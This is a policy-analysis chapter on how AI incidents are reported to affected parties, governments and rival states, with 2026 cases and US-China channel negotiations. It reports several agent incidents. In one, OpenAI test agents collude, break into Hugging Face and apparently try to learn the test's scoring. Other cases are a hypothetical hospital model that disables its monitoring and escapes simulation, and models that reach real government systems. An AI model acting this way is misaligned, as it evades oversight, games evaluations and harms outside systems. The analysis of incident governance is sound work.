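Release rules can't prevent every failure, because an AI system can do damage before its developer releases it. Several of the failures that alarmed officials in 2026 happened while companies were training or testing their models. After such a failure, someone has to decide whom to tell, how soon and how much. A government that wants to stay ahead of its rivals may decide differently from one that only wants to limit the damage.

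### Who learns what, and when

In October 2026, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices that divide incident response into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that get around its operator's limits. If a hacker planted the instructions, the agencies treat the actions as instructed and the event as mainly an ordinary cybersecurity problem. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the computer system is the target in a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI is the source of a control incident.

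The definition covers testing as well as use, and an incident can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. So the case of the hospital model that switched off its monitoring software would probably qualify, although California's law excludes it.

Suppose that, during a test, the hospital model leaves its simulated network and changes settings at a real hospital. The developer's staff may be the first to notice, when they see the agent working where it shouldn't be, or the hospital's staff may be, when they find a setting they didn't change. Only that organisation knows until it contacts the other, so the agencies advise developers to give outsiders a way to report trouble. The developer then contains the incident by stopping the agent, cutting off its access and keeping the records. The hospital has to know by this point because its staff must check its machines.

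Notification comes next. The agencies list the affected parties first, then the government, then the public, though they don't present the order as a ranking. The investigation overlaps with these steps and may take much longer. The developer has most of the evidence, so outsiders depend on it to share the records unless a court or regulator can force it to. Publication helps people who had no part in the incident, such as another hospital that is about to buy the same model.

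National aims matter little while a company's staff are trying to stop the agent, since a government rarely gains from letting it run. An exception might be an agent that has entered a rival's network and is collecting useful information. National aims matter more once people outside the company need to know about the incident. Officials may want to be told before a foreign victim is, to classify the evidence, or to keep the findings quiet because they embarrass a leading company or reveal what its best model can do.

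### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI could not have counted on keeping the break-in private, because Hugging Face was a separate company with its own records and reasons to ask questions.

METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been communicating, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Other developers that had assumed their agents were working separately now have a reason to check. A rival state could read the same report, but it would learn more about a fault in OpenAI's testing than about how to build a better model.

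OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit gives developers a reason to prevent the next incident, but also a legal reason to say less about it. Aviation reduces this problem by keeping accident investigations separate from decisions about blame, but the United States has no such arrangement for AI.

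No American AI law clearly required OpenAI to report what had happened. According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), Congress hasn't decided what counts as an incident or who should investigate one, and the state laws don't cover a case like Hugging Face. In California, for example, losing control of a model counts as an incident only if someone is hurt. The testing framework the White House finalised in August didn't include a process for public reporting either. The European Union does require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, so an American company may have to report an incident to the EU but not to the US government.

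The outside investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation. A company might refuse to cooperate if it faced a lawsuit or if its agents had harmed only people who didn't notice. The public learned a good deal about the Hugging Face incident, but the next investigation could be much less open without anyone breaking an AI law.

### A Pentagon official writes the protocols

The White House began to fill this gap after a less serious incident. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website instead of a practice form. Anthropic itself reported this to the government, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised.

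President Trump's Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, citing Axios, the force called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. The same report notes that the demand included no penalty and no way to check compliance.

At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force put the Pentagon's Emil Michael in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials, according to Hoefer, who links to Semafor's report. That report, *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), also describes a study the task force commissioned from the president's science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks,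 and control of models. Two days after the meeting, Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, said it was considering making incident reports mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). He wanted the process to be timely and comprehensive, and said a company is responsible if its product hacks a website.

It makes sense to involve the Pentagon, which can handle secrets and would need to know quickly if an agent had entered a military network. But Michael is an awkward choice. Anthropic would be reporting its own failures to an official who helped to blacklist it and has publicly called its chief executive a liar. A company in that position will probably report only what it must. It would be especially likely to leave out near misses, which are easiest to hide and which other developers most need to hear about.

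The force also has two jobs, as the Atomic Energy Commission did, because the president told it to keep America in the lead too. These jobs could conflict when officials decide what to do with the reports. If some reports described faults in a model that foreign hospitals were about to buy, the force would have to choose between warning the hospitals and protecting the sale. Having both jobs needn't distort the reports themselves, because officials who want American AI to succeed also want to know where it fails.

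Michael's process could reduce this conflict by requiring companies to tell the people affected, wherever they live, at the same time as the government. Officials could delay this notice only for a stated reason and a fixed number of days. A civilian agency such as NIST could then publish the lessons without naming the victims. The October practices already include notifying affected parties and sharing information publicly, but they are voluntary. If a mandatory process sent reports only to security officials, companies could still choose whether to do either.

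### The cryptographic weaknesses

Two months later, the same two companies made a discovery that tested how countries notify each other. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography protects passwords, payments and state secrets by relying on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. The discovery raised the same questions about whom to tell as a control incident, although no agent had disobeyed anyone, and governments had more at stake.

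| Who | When they learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| The US government | "Promptly" after the discoveries, which the companies made "in recent months" | The weaknesses |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | By December 3, through classified channels | Enough to confirm that the discovery was new and valid |
| The public in every country, including China | December 2 | That AI companies had found something affecting cryptography now in use |
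| The public again | December 5 | Which companies they were, and that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics |

The American warning of December 2, from the NSA and two other agencies, called the threat neither immediate nor widespread. The same day, the NSA separately urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA also told them to find and remove several older methods. Defenders could therefore start work without knowing exactly what the companies had found.

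Britain confirmed the discovery the next day. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner, but gives no date. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the NSA should answer questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret. So a close ally knew by December 3 at the latest, but left decisions about publicity to Washington. In their statement, the companies mention telling only the US government, and it isn't clear when France, Japan or other allies got any private warning.

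Keeping the methods secret is ordinary practice in computer security. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the product's maker, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Here the repair means replacing the mathematics in systems worldwide. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, but CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that Britain's timetable runs to 2031 for the most important services and 2035 for the rest. If officials waited until the last British system had moved before publishing, the details would stay secret for about nine years. Whitehouse said that 70 percent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, which may make the wait less dangerous.

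A researcher who cared only about public safety would also have withheld the methods, because criminals could have used them before most people had changed their systems. Secrecy served both safety and national advantage, so it isn't evidence of which took priority.

Telling Washington first also has an innocent explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI are both American, and the NSA advises on how to protect the government's secrets. But the NSA also reads foreign governments' communications, and a weakness that others don't know about is useful for that. No one has shown that it exploited these weaknesses. The most informative fact would be the date it learned of them. Officials could easily attribute a delay of two weeks to checking the mathematics, but a delay of five months would be harder to explain. The companies are withholding their exact discovery timelines, so outsiders can't tell how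 long the delay was.

AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The request could have been a safety measure, to keep more dangerous discoveries from leaking, or a way to limit how many people knew what the NSA knew. The companies' statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same things, and AFP took this to mean that the tests are continuing. Companies usually make this argument about rivals when they want to release something sooner, but here they used it to defend testing that the NSA reportedly wanted them to suspend.

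There may be more such disputes that the public hasn't heard about. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, reports that Axios described the NSA's oversight of unreleased models as "a secret regulatory regime". According to the same report, the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. If so, the government has held American companies back more often than the Fable case alone suggests. But outsiders can't tell whether it was protecting the public, keeping a capability to itself, or both.

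The Hugging Face incident was handled more openly than the cryptographic weaknesses, for reasons besides anyone's good intentions. The victim could speak publicly, the event was over and could be investigated, and the findings were safe to publish. The cryptographic weaknesses had no single victim, and nobody could fix them quickly. A fair test of the government's motives would be how it handled an incident that was safe to publish but embarrassing for American AI abroad.

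### A channel between Washington and Beijing

Some incidents will cross the border between rivals. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure that, during an internal exercise in June, one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an ally and could simply ask what had happened. If the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have found American software inside a government health system and might well have concluded that the United States was attacking it.

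In China, a Tsinghua University scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina also warns that each side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. She considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommends narrow projects, such as technical exchanges on testing and a way to communicate about incidents. Her colleague Xiao (2026) also argues, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

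The two governments had already held one official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

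Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start again, and announced the result after their Washington summit in September. The White House fact sheet described a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". It also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the fact sheet doesn't define an incident.

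In a one-page statement, China's Foreign Ministry promised a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents and a dialogue in November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, calls the statement "light on details". EconoTimes reports that the ministry called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", so it didn't use the name the leaders had supposedly agreed on. The difference probably doesn't matter much, but if the two governments use different names for the forum, they may also differ about what they have promised to report.

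On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had negotiated the channel, said the two countries would establish a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These were American expectations, and China's public summary didn't list the same subjects.

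A week later, the thresholds, staff and duties had still not been publicly settled. The threshold matters because, as Stan reports, the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats. An AI agent out of control in a power grid would presumably qualify, but a hospital model with a hidden fault probably wouldn't, even if hospitals in both countries had bought it. The cryptographic weaknesses would threaten national security, but they weren't an accident, and a full explanation would warn Beijing while also giving it information it could use in an attack.

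Whether an alert arrives in time could depend on who handles it. In the United States, the Treasury negotiated the channel while a Pentagon official was designing the process for companies' reports. A warning about OpenAI's agents might therefore have to go from the company to the Pentagon, then to another department, before anyone called Beijing. Nobody has announced which office in Beijing would answer. If four offices each took six hours to approve a message, it would arrive a day after the incident, and China might already have retaliated.

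The governments also haven't explained what a country should do when it receives an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. He uses Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as his model. Even with a hotline, someone still has to decide whether to shut down a data centre or let the other side examine its records.

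### Whether the November dialogue took place

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, around the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders on the 18th and 19th. Bessent had said the meeting would advance the new dialogue, but it isn't clear whether the dialogue itself held a session. As of November 17, the governments hadn't announced a date for it, and NPR's account of the trip, published by KJZZ as *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), mentions no session. The article does report Trump's announcement that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, without details of what these would be or when officials would negotiate them.

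Bessent also said on November 20 that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. An unwritten promise about "major" operations is easy to keep and hard to check. Still, even talking about guardrails was a change for Trump, who had said in September that he was reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve the American lead. NPR connects the change to growing technical outages in the United States, so the government may again have moved only after the public saw failures.

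None of this slowed the competition. On November 16, two days before the leaders' summit began, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had already warned that dialogue must not drift towards "global governance". For now, the two countries have agreed to prevent misunderstandings while each keeps trying to win. Nuclear operators did something similar when they exchanged visits before the Cold War ended.

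The two governments' interests usefully coincide here, since neither wants a war over a software fault. The agreement is evidence against the broad claim that rivals can't cooperate on safety at all, but it isn't evidence that either would give up an advantage for safety.

### What rivals can share

Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices could be risky, because some safety knowledge also helps people build more dangerous systems. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether cooperation in a given field could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation between rivals.

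Suppose American and Chinese officials agreed on a protocol, or standard procedure, for reporting AI incidents. Every alert would give the time of the incident, the kind of system involved, whether anyone had stopped the system, how to recognise its activity, and how severe the incident was on a scale from 1 to 5. Neither side would learn from the blank form how to build a better model, though a completed form could reveal something about the model that failed.

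Rules for testing can be almost as safe to share. Chinese evaluators could learn from their American counterparts how many test runs without a failure it takes to show that a model rarely fails. The arithmetic is standard statistics, but if both sides used it, each would better understand what the other meant by "tested".

Dangerous-capability tests are much harder to share. To find out whether a model can attack a computer network, evaluators need realistic tasks and methods that draw out the model's best performance. Those methods could help a rival's engineers get more hacking ability out of a model they already have, and a large set of tasks with known solutions could help train the next one. The results are also sensitive. If CAISI told Beijing how an unreleased American model had scored, it would reveal the size of the American lead, and perhaps how soon China needed to catch up.

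Verification falls between these cases. Engineers from both countries could study how to confirm that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model without revealing much about their own data centres in the process. An actual inspection could reveal more, since a visitor might learn how the chips are connected or find a way to break in later. Joint research could at least identify methods that reveal less. This research would be worth doing before anyone agrees to slow down, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model restraint is easier when each side can see quickly whether the other has broken away.

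Allies can share more, and government safety institutes already do. In November 2024, institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Union launched an international network in San Francisco. China was not a founding member. In the network's first joint test, some members tested a downloadable version of Meta's Llama on subjects such as academic knowledge. Rivals could copy this exercise at little risk, since both could already obtain the model and the questions weren't dangerous. It would still be useful, because results can depend on how each institute runs a test, as GLM-5.2's two different ExploitBench scores suggest.

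The closest partners share more. The American and British institutes have tested unreleased models together, and the NCSC received its warning about cryptography through classified channels. But close sharing can make an institute look less neutral to everyone else. A British official who relies on American secrets has a reason to avoid embarrassing Washington, and Chinese officials may doubt any joint report about a Chinese model, even if its numbers are accurate. Tests that Chinese engineers can repeat would do more to address those doubts than assurances of good faith.

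### Warnings withheld and warnings exploited

Sceptics doubt that either government would use the incident channel in a serious emergency. A government that sends a warning admits to its rival that a laboratory has lost control of something, and it may reveal a model that the rival didn't know existed. Under the deterrence plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*, that knowledge could even prompt sabotage. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in EconoTimes, expects distrust to hinder progress and suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

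After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, the Soviet Union did not announce the accident publicly until April 28, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Later that year, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to notify each other of nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. Other countries can measure radiation, which helps to enforce the rule. An AI agent that copies files in a foreign network may leave no trace that anyone recognises, so a government that stays silent about it is less likely to be found out.

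A government can also refuse to use a channel. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Either government could close an AI channel to show its anger about chips or Taiwan, perhaps when an accident was most likely to be mistaken for an attack.

An alert without evidence may do little good between governments that expect each other to lie, because a state that deliberately sent an agent into a rival's network could report the intrusion as an accident. As an invented example, suppose that of 100 serious intrusions by a rival's agents, 5 are accidents and 95 are attacks. If the rival sends an alert for 90 percent of its accidents and falsely reports 10 percent of its attacks as accidents, the receiving government gets on average 4.5 true alerts and 9.5 false ones.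 An alert then raises the chance that the intrusion was an accident from 5 percent to 32 percent, which is probably too low to reassure the receiving government's military. If the rival lies about only 1 percent of its attacks, the same alert raises the chance to 83 percent.

The sceptics are probably right about incidents that a government can hide or that would expose its best model. They are less convincing about incidents that the other side has already noticed. By then silence protects very little, and the government whose agent has escaped has a selfish reason to explain before anyone retaliates. It could make its explanation more believable by sending details that let the other side recognise and block the agent, then stopping the activity at a time it had announced. An attacker would be reluctant to do this because it would end the attack. Requiring governments to send such details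 within a few hours would therefore make honest alerts easier to tell from false ones, but the channel's public terms don't include such a duty.
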